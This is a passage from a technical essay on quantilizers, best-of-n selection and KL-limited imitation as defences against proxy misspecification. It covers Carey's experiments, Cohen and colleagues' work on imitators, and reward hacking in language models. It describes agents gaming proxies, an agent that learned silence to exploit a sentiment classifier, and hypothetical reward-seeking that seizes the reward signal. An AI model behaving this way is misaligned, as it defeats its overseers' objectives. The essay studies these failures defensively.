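where *r*, a number between 0 and 1, makes the probabilities sum to 1. The middle line matters only when several actions tie at the threshold. Suppose four equally likely plans score 10, 8, 8 and 1, and *q* is one half. The plan that scores 10 gets a probability of 0.5, and the two tied plans get 0.25 each. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also splits ties in proportion to base probability. At *q* = 1 the quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer that considers only actions the base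 distribution contains.

Now let C(*x*) be any cost that is never negative. The quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the density-ratio bound of the previous section, with *W* = 1/*q*, gives

E_π_q[C] ≤ (1/*q*) · E_p[C].

If actions drawn from the base distribution cause an average of $100 of damage per decision, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most $1,000 on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $10,000. These bounds hold even if nobody knows which actions cause the damage.

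A quantilizer also gets the highest average proxy score of any strategy with this protection. Suppose that, for every non-negative cost function, a strategy π has an expected cost at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. For any action *x*, one such function is 1 for *x* and 0 for all other actions. Its expected value is π(*x*) under the strategy and *p*(*x*) under the base distribution, so π(*x*) can be at most *p*(*x*)/*q*. To score as high as possible, the strategy must give each action this maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities sum to 1. The maximum probabilities for the top fraction *q* of the base distribution sum to 1, so the result is the quantilizer.

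Best-of-10 also never makes an action more than ten times as likely, so it has the same cost bound as a 0.1-quantilizer. In the thousand-plan example, both choose the flawed top plan about 1% of the time. But best-of-10 sometimes draws ten mediocre plans, so its average proxy score is 91.0 instead of the quantilizer's 95.05, and its average true value is 86.0 instead of 90.05.

### Choosing the fraction

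The cost bound leaves *q* open. A different derivation of the quantilizer, also due to Taylor, settles it. Suppose the user knows only that the average absolute proxy error on the base distribution is at most *k*, and wants the highest true value that they can guarantee. An imagined adversary then chooses the true objective within that limit. Underrated actions would only help the agent, so the adversary uses the whole allowance to make one action overrated, namely the action with the highest density ratio. If that ratio is *W*, the agent loses *kW*. For any given *W*, the quantilizer with *q* = 1/*W* has the highest proxy score, so the best guarantee has the form

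guaranteed true value = S(π_q) − *k*/*q*,

where S(π_q) is the quantilizer's average proxy score. If this is negative for every *q*, and doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should do nothing.

In the thousand-plan example, *k* is 0.5 and the average proxy score of the top fraction *q* is 100.05 − 50*q*. The guarantee is therefore

100.05 − 50*q* − 0.5/*q*.

Here it is also the actual true value, because the only flawed plan ranks first and every quantilizer includes it.

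| Fraction *q* | Plans in the draw | Average proxy score | Average proxy error | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50.05 | 0.5 | 49.55 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 75.05 | 1 | 74.05 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 90.05 | 2.5 | 87.55 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95.05 | 5 | 90.05 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 97.55 | 10 | 87.55 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 99.05 | 25 | 74.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.55 | 50 | 49.55 |
| 0.001 (maximizer) | 1 | 100 | 500 | −400 |

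The derivative of the guarantee is −50 + 0.5/*q*², which is zero at *q* = 0.1. We can also see this without calculus. The flawed plan takes a fixed 500 points off the total score of the plans in the draw. The top 100 plans have a total score of 9,505, so they average 90.05 after the deduction. Adding the next plan, which scores 90.0, would lower this average, and so would removing the lowest plan in the draw, which scores 90.1. In general, adding the next plan raises the guarantee as long as that plan's proxy score is above the current guarantee.

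Demski and Garrabrant describe the risk level as a knob that, when turned up, seems to improve performance but also increases the danger, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The table shows the same pattern, with a move from the top 10% to the top 1% raising the proxy score by 4.5 points and lowering the true value by 40.5. An operator might not notice the drop for some time, because nine in ten draws from the top 1% still give a plan whose true value equals its score.

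Choosing the fraction *q* well requires a good estimate of *k*, because with these proxy scores the best *q* is √(*k*/50). If *k* is 0.5, someone who believes it is 0.005 will pick the top 1% and do no better than the base distribution, and someone who believes it is 50 will set *q* to 1 and get the same 49.55. Underestimating *k* is riskier than overestimating it, because larger underestimates lead towards −400, while no overestimate can push *q* above 1 and make the result worse than the base distribution.

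### Why the quantilizer keeps the top of the ranking

If the highest scores are the most suspicious, it seems odd to leave them in the draw. In the thousand-plan example, dropping the top plan from the top 100 would raise the true value from 90.05 to 95, and always taking plan 999 would raise it to 99.9.

Both improvements depend on knowing where the error is. If the user knows only that *k* is 0.5, the adversary can move the error to any plan that remains. Drawing from the 90th to the 99th percentile leaves 90 plans, each about 11.1 times as likely as under the base distribution. Their average proxy score is 94.55 and the guarantee is 88.99, so cutting the top 1% lowers both. Always taking the plan at the 99th percentile is far worse. It scores 99 but is 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the guarantee is 99 − 500 = −401. The random draw protects the agent because a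 large error in one plan does little damage if the agent seldom takes that plan.

With other knowledge, the best policy may exclude the highest-scoring actions, for example if the proxy error is likely to grow quickly with the score. Someone who knows the full distributions of true value and of error can calculate which percentile has the highest expected true value and always take the action there, without randomizing. But small mistakes about the distributions can change the answer a lot.

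### When the proxy can also underrate

The guarantee accounts for hidden losses but not hidden gains. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies what happens when both are possible. In Carey's *robust reward problem*, the agent has an explicit reward, which is the proxy, and a set of human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. The true value of an action is its explicit reward plus an unknown implicit reward, so the implicit reward is the proxy error with its sign reversed. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if the implicit reward averages at least −*k* over them. The assumption is that people who forget to put a requirement into the proxy should still mostly respect it when they act.

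This condition uses a plain average, so hidden gains can offset hidden losses. Suppose the implicit reward never exceeds some limit *b*. Then *b* minus the implicit reward is a non-negative cost, and it averages at most *k* + *b* over the demonstrations. The quantilizer multiplies that average by at most 1/*q*, which gives

guaranteed true value = S(π_q) + *b* − (*k* + *b*)/*q*.

With *b* = 0 this is Taylor's guarantee. Carey shows that, whenever such a limit exists, no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with the right *q*. But even a modest *b* can lower the guarantee substantially. If ordinary plans may be worth up to 10 points more than they score, the best fraction for the thousand plans rises from 10% to about 46%, and the guarantee falls from 90.05 to 64.2. This is because small hidden gains on hundreds of plans can offset a much larger hidden loss on one plan, leaving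 the average unchanged.

The result changes if hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not. The adversary can then assign a very large gain to the action that the agent takes least often relative to the demonstrators. That gain keeps the average over the demonstrations high enough for the adversary to impose the maximum loss on the actions that the agent favours. Carey proves that a mixture of imitation and optimization can then guarantee no more than the better of pure imitation and pure optimization.

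If neither gains nor losses have a limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. Suppose plan 500 is worth a million points more than its score and plan 950 is worth a million less. These errors cancel under the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer never picks plan 500 but 1% of the time picks plan 950, so it loses an average of 10,000 points. Larger errors would increase this loss without limit.

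| Limit on implicit reward (*k* = 0.5) | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guarantee for the thousand plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 90.05 |
| Never above 10 | Quantilizer, *q* ≈ 0.46 | 64.2 |
| Never below −20 | Maximizer | 80 |
| Never below −500 | Imitation | 49.55 |
| None | Imitation | 49.55 |

An upper limit on hidden gains is plausible for a narrow task where the proxy already counts nearly everything good. It is much less plausible for an agent whose ordinary actions can have large effects far into the future, because such an agent can do harm just by taking some useful actions less often than people do. MIRI's announcement lists a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

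Carey also shows why adding an imitation bonus to the proxy does not protect against loss as a random draw does. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the proxy and the bonus usually chooses a single action. When actions vary continuously, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss is unlimited however much weight the bonus has.

### Three tests with human demonstrations

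Carey tested quantilizers in three environments, each with a proxy that differs from the true objective.

| Environment | Human demonstrations | Proxy | True objective | What the proxy maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
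| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked whole episodes by their total proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction *q*. Carey reported results for *q* = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. For comparison, Carey also trained one network to imitate all the demonstrations and a reinforcement-learning agent to maximize the proxy.

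Quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the proxy maximizer in all three environments. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was also substantially better than imitation, but the others were little better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect from the theory. Video Pinball is the only one of the three with an upper limit on the implicit reward, since the penalty for trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. Quantilizers therefore have a guarantee there and none in Hopper. But the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, not a network that imitates one from limited data. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 episodes in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Hopper, forward lean also correlated with better performance among the human players, so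 selecting for it selected better demonstrations. The experiments are good evidence that imitating people avoids the worst proxy failures, but only the Hopper results are evidence that the selection step adds anything.

### Repeated decisions

Many tasks consist of a series of choices, and quantilizing each choice separately differs from quantilizing the whole series. Taylor illustrates this with two independent games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its reward. The base distribution is uniform, and *q* is one eighth.

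An agent that quantilizes the pair of games draws evenly from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that sum to at least 1.5. No pair becomes more than 8 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. An agent that quantilizes each game separately draws both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. Those pairs make up only 1/64 of the base distribution, so each becomes 64 times as likely. If all the hidden cost lies in that corner, the expected cost is also 64 times that of the base distribution. The separate quantilizer earns more on average, 1.875 against 1.667, because it applies more optimization pressure.

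The factor grows exponentially with the number of choices. Ten separate choices at *q* = 0.1 can multiply the expected cost by ten billion. Keeping the factor for the whole series at 10 would require a *q* of about 0.79 for each of ten choices. For 100 choices, it would require about 0.98, which is close to plain imitation. Quantilizing the whole series at once avoids this growth but requires comparing complete plans, and there may be far too many to sample.

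One solution is to assume that the total cost of a series of choices is the sum of a separate cost for each choice. Quantilizing each choice separately then raises each expected cost, and therefore their sum, by at most a factor of 1/*q*. Under this assumption, separate quantilization is as safe as joint quantilization.

Taylor also gives an example in which the assumption of additive costs fails badly. An AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and under the base distribution it does each half the time. Unknown to its designers, another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. Suppose the trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI. Each trade is only twice as likely as under the base distribution, so someone who assumes additive costs would conclude that the expected cost has at most doubled. But the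 base distribution would produce that exact sequence with a probability of one in 2 to the power of a million. Separate quantilizers would also be very unlikely to produce it, but under the additive-cost assumption, an agent that wrote the program on purpose would be judged acceptable.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and each action sets the probabilities of the next state. Kosoy assumes the hidden cost is a penalty for being in certain states, added up over time with the same discounting as the proxy reward. The penalty is also assumed to average at most *k* over the states the base policy visits. A policy is *quantilal* if it has the highest guaranteed value against every such penalty.

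The adversary's best choice is to put the whole penalty on the state that the new policy visits most often relative to the base policy. Write μ_π and μ_p for the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy, here counted over states alone. The guaranteed value is then

average proxy reward under μ_π − *k* · max over *s* of μ_π(*s*)/μ_p(*s*).

This has the same form as before, but uses a ratio of occupancies instead of a ratio of action probabilities. In the previous section's example of an agent that slips into a bad state, the occupancy ratio for that state is only 4/3, even though the new policy is twice as likely to slip at each step.

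If the agent could spend its time in any mixture of states, the solution would be ordinary quantilization over states. In practice it has to pass through some states to reach others, so the solution is no longer just the top fraction of a ranking. The problem is still a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently, because the balance between time entering and leaving each state is a linear equation and the limit on each occupancy ratio is the linear inequality μ_π(*s*) ≤ *W*·μ_p(*s*). Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that an exact solution takes only polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

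With ordinary exponential discounting, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, as some optimal policy does. Unlike an optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. The method also requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. In the share-trading example, the states may have to include the recorded file. The dangerous program is then a separate state with a minute base probability, and it shows up in the occupancy ratio. But the number of states also doubles with every trade, so an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states no longer helps much.

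*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a related method to rewards that are false in some states. Its agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is high enough. The agent's regret is bounded if few states have false rewards.

### Building one, and work since 2025

The obvious way to build a quantilizer is to train a generative model on human behaviour and draw samples until one scores above the threshold, which takes 1/*q* draws on average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 post, argues that this is inefficient. Selecting the top 1% amounts to log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of optimization and takes about 100 draws, and each further bit doubles the number of draws. Training a larger model for longer may improve the answers with less compute.

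The post's other objection, which is harder to fix, is that the 1/*q* limit applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If the base distribution contains a brilliant solution once in a billion draws, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in ten million. Making *q* smaller raises that limit but loosens the cost bound by the same factor. A commenter replies that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer, only to be safer than other kinds of optimizer when a little selection is enough. That seems right, but a little selection is not enough for most of the tasks for which people would want a superhuman agent.

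Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it modifies itself or creates new agents. MIRI's announcement is more optimistic, because a quantilizer will rarely hand control to a maximizer if doing so is rare under the base distribution. These claims are compatible because the cost bound covers the decision to build a successor, but limits the harm from the successor only if building a harmful one is rare under the base distribution.

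The *Quantilization* topic page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appeared, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Only one of the 19 posts it lists is from after 2024, but recent machine-learning papers have arrived at similar rules from different starting points.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Sriraman and Block, adds a penalty to best-of-*n* for any probability above *M* times the base model's. A policy incurs no penalty if its density ratio never exceeds *M*, which is the quantilizer's cap with *q* = 1/*M*. Sriraman and Block prove that, with suitable tuning, the method's performance does not decay as the number of samples grows. They measure performance by win rate, the probability that an output is better than one from the base model. A disaster counts as one lost comparison, so the 0.1-quantilizer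 on the thousand plans would still have its win rate of about 94% if the flawed plan were worth −40,000.

The connection is closer in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which keeps the density ratio between a lower limit and an upper limit in every state. With a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1/*q*, its optimal policy has the ratio

*w* = (1/*q*) / (1 + (1/*q* − 1)·exp(−*A*/λ)),

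where *A* is how far an action's estimated long-run reward exceeds a baseline for that state, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the ratio away from its limits. As λ shrinks towards zero, the ratio becomes 1/*q* for every action above the baseline and 0 for every action below it, which is exactly a quantilizer.

With a uniform starting policy, the paper's method becomes a version of the cross-entropy method, an older technique that keeps the top fraction of samples, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. Repetition removes a quantilizer's protection because each round limits an action's probability only relative to the previous round. After ten rounds of keeping the top half, an action can be 1,024 times as likely as under the original base distribution, even though no round more than doubled its probability.

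## Where a trustworthy base distribution could come from

The quantilizer's cost bound depends on a base distribution that someone has to supply. For the bound to be useful, actions drawn from this distribution must have a low expected hidden cost, meaning that on average they do little harm that the proxy leaves out. Useful actions must also be common enough for selection to find them. A program must be able to sample from the distribution, and methods such as KL penalties also require the probability of any given action.

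### One solution in a million tries

On hard tasks, low hidden damage and good coverage of solutions conflict. Suppose one in a million actions from the base distribution solves the task, and the proxy ranks those solutions at the top. To always succeed, a quantilizer must sample from only the top millionth of actions (*q* = 10⁻⁶), so its expected hidden damage can be a million times that of the base distribution. If actions from the base distribution do one cent of hidden damage on average, the quantilizer's expected damage can be as high as $10,000 per decision.

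Accepting a lower success rate reduces the bound on a quantilizer's risk of catastrophe only in proportion. Let *s* be the probability that a base action solves the task and *c* the probability that it causes a catastrophe. A quantilizer that succeeds with probability *P* uses *q* = *s*/*P*, so its risk of catastrophe is at most *c*/*q* = *P*·*c*/*s*. To keep this bound below 1% while always succeeding, catastrophes must be more than a hundred times rarer than solutions. If one base action in a million solves the task, fewer than one in 100 million can cause a catastrophe. Establishing this by sampling would take about 300 million samples without a catastrophe, because *n* such samples show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

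The post *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes a scheme in which a quantilizer selects question-answering systems, which then supply the scoring function and the base distribution for the next round. The ratio here is probably worse than one to one, because for each system that fits the data and has the intended values, many others fit less well and have different but equally coherent values. The probability of catastrophe is then larger than the fraction selection has to reach, so the bound *c*/*q* exceeds 1.

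### Where the costly actions rank

The bound is for the worst case of where the harmful actions fall in the ranking. In a new set of 1,000 equally likely plans, 990 are mediocre, with a score and a true value of 10. Nine are good, with both at 90, and the last scores 100 but is worth −400. Drawing from the top 10% gives an average true value of 13.1, because 90 of those 100 plans are mediocre. The top 1% gives 41, and the top 0.1% gives −400. If every high-scoring plan were harmful, no fraction would help, and the only remedy would be a better proxy.

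Another rule is to draw from all plans that score within a certain percentage of the highest score. In this example, a 10% margin requires a score of at least 90, which excludes the mediocre plans however many there are, but a 5% margin leaves only the flawed plan. This rule is less likely than a quantilizer to include mediocre plans, but more likely to select only flawed ones.

Designers can also make good plans more common. An agent that has to make one paperclip, with its score capped at one and wire and simple tools within reach, has many harmless ways to earn the full score. In the numerical example, turning 90 mediocre plans into good ones raises the value of the top 10% from 13.1 to 85.1. This approach relies on people correctly predicting that harmless plans exist, which is easy for paperclips and much harder for a cure for cancer.

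### Safe defaults and human demonstrations

The easiest base distribution to check is a safe default action with random noise added, such as a robot arm that stays still except for small random movements. Engineers can run it for months and measure the damage directly. But random actions rarely achieve anything useful. If a task takes 20 correct yes-or-no choices in a row, random choices succeed about once in a million tries, and if it takes 40, about once in a trillion. Evidence that noise is safe for one kind of action also doesn't show that it is safe for others, since random commands on a company's server are much more dangerous than random twitches of an arm.

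Human behaviour covers many more useful actions. MIRI's announcement suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. The evidence that the hidden cost is low then comes from records of what happened when people acted this way, such as accident rates, insurance claims and audits. These records are relevant only if those people faced the same situations as the agent and were not already exploiting the proxy. A discussion under the post *when to use quantilization* considers a school that picks a new teacher at random from those with good enough results. This works if "counterfeit performance" among the teachers is limited. If they all teach to the test as hard as they can, the base distribution is bad before any selection.

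Demonstrations are also slow to collect. For the Hopper experiment described in the previous section, Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 episodes in about four hours. At that pace, behaviour that occurs once in a million episodes would appear about once every 1,000 hours. If none of the 3,835 episodes contained a disaster, that would show only that the disaster rate is below about 0.08%, and a 0.01-quantilizer could raise a rate of that size to 7.8%.

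An exact prediction of one person in one situation may leave little to select from. If the person takes the same action 99.999% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at least 99.99% of the time. One way to get more variety is to predict what the person would do after small irrelevant changes, such as a different order of options or a slightly warmer room, and to mix the predictions. But some changes turn out to be relevant, as when a warmer room leads to worse decisions about whether to wear a jacket outside.

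### Large consequences that cancel

Accident records leave out distant consequences. An email sent an hour late may change who meets whom and so have large effects decades later, some good and some bad. The butterfly-effect objection to quantilizers is that these effects may cancel under the base distribution, while selection keeps the bad ones and drops some of the good ones that offset them.

Suppose each action has a side effect that is equally likely to be worth plus or minus a million points. If these side effects are unrelated to the proxy score, they cancel on average for a quantilizer, as they do under the base distribution. The quantilizer's guarantee is still useless, because it bounds only the expected harm and ignores the benefits. The expected harm under the base distribution is 500,000 points, so the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 5 million points.

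A slight relationship between side effects and score is enough to cause the problem. In the original thousand-plan example, the top 10% of plans score 1.56 standard deviations above the average. If side effects are linearly related to the score with a correlation of −0.001, selection lowers their average by 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 1.56, or about 1,560 points, while raising the proxy score by 45 points. Detecting such a small correlation would take about four million observations, and nobody can observe these effects. The correlation could just as well be positive, so someone who considers both signs equally likely has no reason to expect a loss, but the objection is serious for anyone who wants a guarantee.

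For a fully general, autonomous agent, the post *when to use quantilization* assumes unlimited effects in both directions, so only pure imitation has a guarantee. The post describes this as some consolation, because projects such as brain emulation would imitate human reasoning, though the resulting minds would be faster than people, not better at thinking. MIRI's announcement mentions a "targeted-impact" version of the quantilizer, which needs low impact only in some restricted domain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that this seems to produce the same algorithm. If so, the versions differ only in which costs the guarantee covers.

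### The gap between an imitator and the person

Nobody has the exact distribution of human behaviour, so developers use a model trained to predict it. They usually judge this imitator by how accurately it predicts human behaviour outside its training data. High accuracy shows that the imitator gives a high probability to what people do, but it is much weaker evidence that the imitator rules out what they never do.

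*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed how an optimizer can exploit this gap. In a version of the paper's simplest case, a person never presses a certain button, and an imitator presses it 0.1% of the time. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.001, so the imitator looks almost perfect. But a policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator and infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button.

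Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives less initial weight to hypotheses that take longer programs to express. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the person. There is a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and from then on predicts the behaviour that earns the agent nearly the highest possible reward.
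2. The variant's program is longer by Δ bits, which describe the event, the reward function, and a search for high-reward behaviour. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until the event occurs, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. The agent can switch to it permanently at a total KL cost of about Δ bits.

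If Δ is 30, the imitator gives this behaviour a probability of about one in a billion, and switching to it adds 20.8 nats (natural-logarithm units, as used so far) of KL. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00002 per action, which looks negligible. If near-maximal reward requires something terrible, such as seizing control of the reward signal, a KL limit can prevent it only if the limit is tight over the agent's whole lifetime.

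More demonstrations help very little. As they accumulate, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A cap on the density ratio over the whole course of behaviour protects much better here than a KL limit. With a cap of 100, behaviour with a probability of one in a billion can rise to at most one in ten million. A KL limit of log 100, or 4.6, lets the agent choose it about a quarter of the time. A limit on total variation is even worse, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the only actions it allows to become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the person.

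One experiment tested the idea on a real model, using Mixtral, an openly released language model, as the imitator. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward the more positive they were. The network's design kept the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral within a limit of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

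With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence and continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged Mixtral's own teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%. In longer conversations with the same budget, the agent was silent at least as often.

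Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about *e*¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers the student with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from real people than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that a small KL budget can allow a lasting switch to simple, inhuman behaviour. It does not show that a language model assigns probability to reward-seeking in particular, and silence may use little of that budget simply because blank lines are common in web text.

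### Asking for help instead of guessing

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps only hypotheses with enough weight compared with those ranked above them, and gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose two hypotheses remain, and one gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while the other gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The pessimistic probabilities are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0. These add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

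If the cut-off is low enough, the true description of the person stays among the remaining hypotheses with high probability. When it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the person, and it never does anything the person would never do.

A lower cut-off keeps more hypotheses, so there is more disagreement and the imitator asks for help more often. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up to a finite number over infinite time. The total number of requests can still grow without limit, in proportion to time to the power 2/3. The paper's bound on the KL divergence between the imitator and the person grows at the same rate, with a huge constant.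 With two actions, an initial weight of one in a thousand for the true description, and a cut-off a hundred times lower, the average bound per step falls below 1 nat only after about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps. The result shows that the imitator eventually becomes accurate, but not within any practical time.

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step, but are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might overlook the same hypothesis. They also acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far an agent can surpass it.

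### Language models and best-of-n

A pretrained language model is the most practical base distribution so far. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting one to write as a good person describing how they would do the task. The output may instead be a plan from someone who mistakenly believes they are good or, more rarely, from a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist. A model is easier to test than people are, because developers can draw millions of outputs and calculate the probability of each. But someone has to recognise the harmful outputs, and a program that does this is another proxy. A commenter on the post thinks an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the trade-off between safety and selection.

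The post's recipe for a quantilizer, drawing 1/*q* outputs and keeping the best, is actually best-of-*n*. Both methods cap the density ratio at 1/*q*, but a quantilizer applies that factor to the whole top fraction *q*, while best-of-*n* approaches it only at the very top. For example, best-of-10 multiplies the probability of an output at the 90th percentile by 3.9, while a 0.1-quantilizer multiplies it by 10. All ten samples miss the top tenth 35% of the time, and best-of-10 then returns an output from below it. Drawing 1,000 samples and choosing at random among the best 100 is a closer approximation with the same cap of 10, but it takes a hundred times as many samples.

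Both methods use only the ranking of outputs, so if a proxy error puts an output first, the output is equally likely whether the error is 5 or 500. Under a KL penalty, however, the best policy multiplies each base probability by an exponential function of the score, as *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* explains. This function has no fixed cap, so an output with an absurdly high score can receive most of the probability. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-*n* that draws a random number of samples. It multiplies the probability of an output at percentile *u* by (λ*u* + 1)·exp(λ(*u* − 1)), where λ is an adjustable parameter. This factor is at most λ + 1, so an engineer can adjust the cap smoothly instead of in whole samples.

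### How often the base model must be right

Best-of-*n* can return a good answer only if one is among its samples. If the base model solves a problem with probability *s*, it takes about 3/*s* samples to have a 95% chance of at least one solution. But more samples also give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs is ε, then the average proxy error of the chosen answer is at most ε·*n*/√(2*n* − 1), or roughly ε·√(*n*/2), by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument in the second section. The table applies both calculations to rewards between 0 and 1.

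| Base success rate | Samples for a 95% chance of a solution | Average proxy error at most | Largest ε that keeps it below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.8 × ε | 0.026 |
| 1% | 299 | 12 × ε | 0.0082 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 122 × ε | 0.00082 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 1,224 × ε | 0.000082 |

When the success rate falls by a factor of 100, the reward model must be ten times as accurate to keep the same guarantee. A better analysis of best-of-*n* cannot remove the growth with √*n*. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the method falls short of the best policy by at least about 0.17·ε·√*n*. In these cases, the answer that causes the shortfall has a base probability of at least 3/*n*, so it is among the samples more than 95% of the time.

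These are worst cases, and information about where the reward model is unreliable can improve on them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of each answer that is unlike the base model's typical output, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. If the penalty is at least as large as the reward model's error, no answer's adjusted score exceeds its true value. The method also needs the penalty to be small for good answers. But a correct answer that the base model produces once in a million tries is atypical too, so the penalty may reject it along with the answers that exploit the reward model.

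## How much optimization a proxy can bear

As optimization pressure increases, true value often rises for a while and then falls. The thousand plans show this for best-of-*n*. The winner's proxy score averages about 100*n*/(*n* + 1). The chance that the draw includes the flawed top plan is about *n*/1,000 while *n* is small, and choosing it costs 500 points. The average true value is therefore roughly

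100*n*/(*n* + 1) − 0.5*n*,

which peaks where (*n* + 1)² = 200, at about *n* = 13. The exact values are:

| Samples *n* | Average proxy score | Chance of taking the flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.05 | 0.1% | 49.55 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 0.5% | 80.9 |
| 13 | 92.9 | 1.3% | 86.4 |
| 30 | 96.8 | 3.0% | 82.0 |
| 100 | 99.1 | 9.5% | 51.5 |
| 222 | 99.6 | 19.9% | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 63% | −216 |

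Beyond *n* = 104, picking the plan with the highest proxy score is worse than picking one at random. Between 13 and 1,000 samples, the proxy score rises by 7 points while the true value falls by about 300. The best *n* depends heavily on the size of the flaw. If the proxy overrated the top plan by 50 points, the best *n* would be about 45. If it overrated the plan by 50,000, the best *n* would be 1, which means no selection.

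*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives a general condition for the turning point. Let V(*u*) be the true value of outcomes at percentile *u* of the proxy ranking. The slope of the best-of-*n* curve is

∫₀¹ V(*u*) · (1 + *n* log *u*) · *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*,

and the curve can turn only where this is zero. The factor 1 + *n* log *u* is positive above the percentile e^(−1/*n*) and negative below it, so a slightly larger *n* moves probability from outcomes below that percentile to outcomes above it. At *n* = 13 the dividing line is at the 92.6th percentile. More samples help as long as the outcomes above the line are, on a weighted average, better than those below.

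The paper's theorem, that true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases, is too general because it is stated for any bounded true reward. For best-of-*n*, the result holds if V(*u*) itself changes direction at most once, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose true value climbs from 0 to 90 over the lowest 90% of outcomes by proxy score, is 0 for the next 9%, and is 100 for the top 1%. Best-of-*n* then averages 52 at *n* = 3, 28 at *n* = 23 and 63 at *n* = 100. An engineer who stopped at the first downturn would settle for an average of 52, although enough samples would bring it close to 100.

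### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

The thousand-plan example includes one bad plan by design. In a more general model, every plan's proxy score is its true value V plus an independent random error X, and we keep only the plans that score at least *t*. The effect of raising *t* depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases.

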